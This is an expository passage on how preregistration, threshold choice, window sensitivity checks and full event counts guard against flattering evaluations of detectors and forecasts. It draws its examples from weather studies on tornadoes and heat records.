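Preregistration is the usual safeguard against choosing cases that flatter a detector. The developer publishes the groups, scores and intended comparisons before seeing the results, which is straightforward for a forecasting contest or a test of a new model. The developer can still choose a flattering window in advance, perhaps because earlier tests showed where the detector does well. Preregistration therefore works best with a count of the omitted events and alarms, which makes such a choice visible.

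Preregistering a study of old records is harder, because the analyst may already know when the tornadoes or flares happened. Taking the definitions from earlier data is a partial substitute. Biegert and colleagues set their thresholds from weather up to the end of 2019 and tested the forecasts on 2020, so the test year's extremes could not influence what counted as extreme. They could have chosen different thresholds, but they also reported results for thresholds from the lowest value in the archive to the highest, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

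Testers can similarly move the start and end of a seasonal window by a few weeks and report whether the conclusion holds. Better still, they can publish the four counts for each month or each type of request, so that readers who distrust the chosen window can choose their own. Very small groups will give noisy scores, though. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the group that exceeded the old heat records by the most had only 28 cases, and some were neighbouring places in the same heatwave.

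Strict preregistration also does harm if it stops analysts from reporting a group whose importance they noticed only later. For example, people planning a test of tornado warnings might not think to separate the first tornado of the day from the rest, but a public warning service would want to know that forecasters miss it more often. The analyst can report such a finding as exploratory, give the counts for all the other groups examined, and define the new group in advance for the next season's test.
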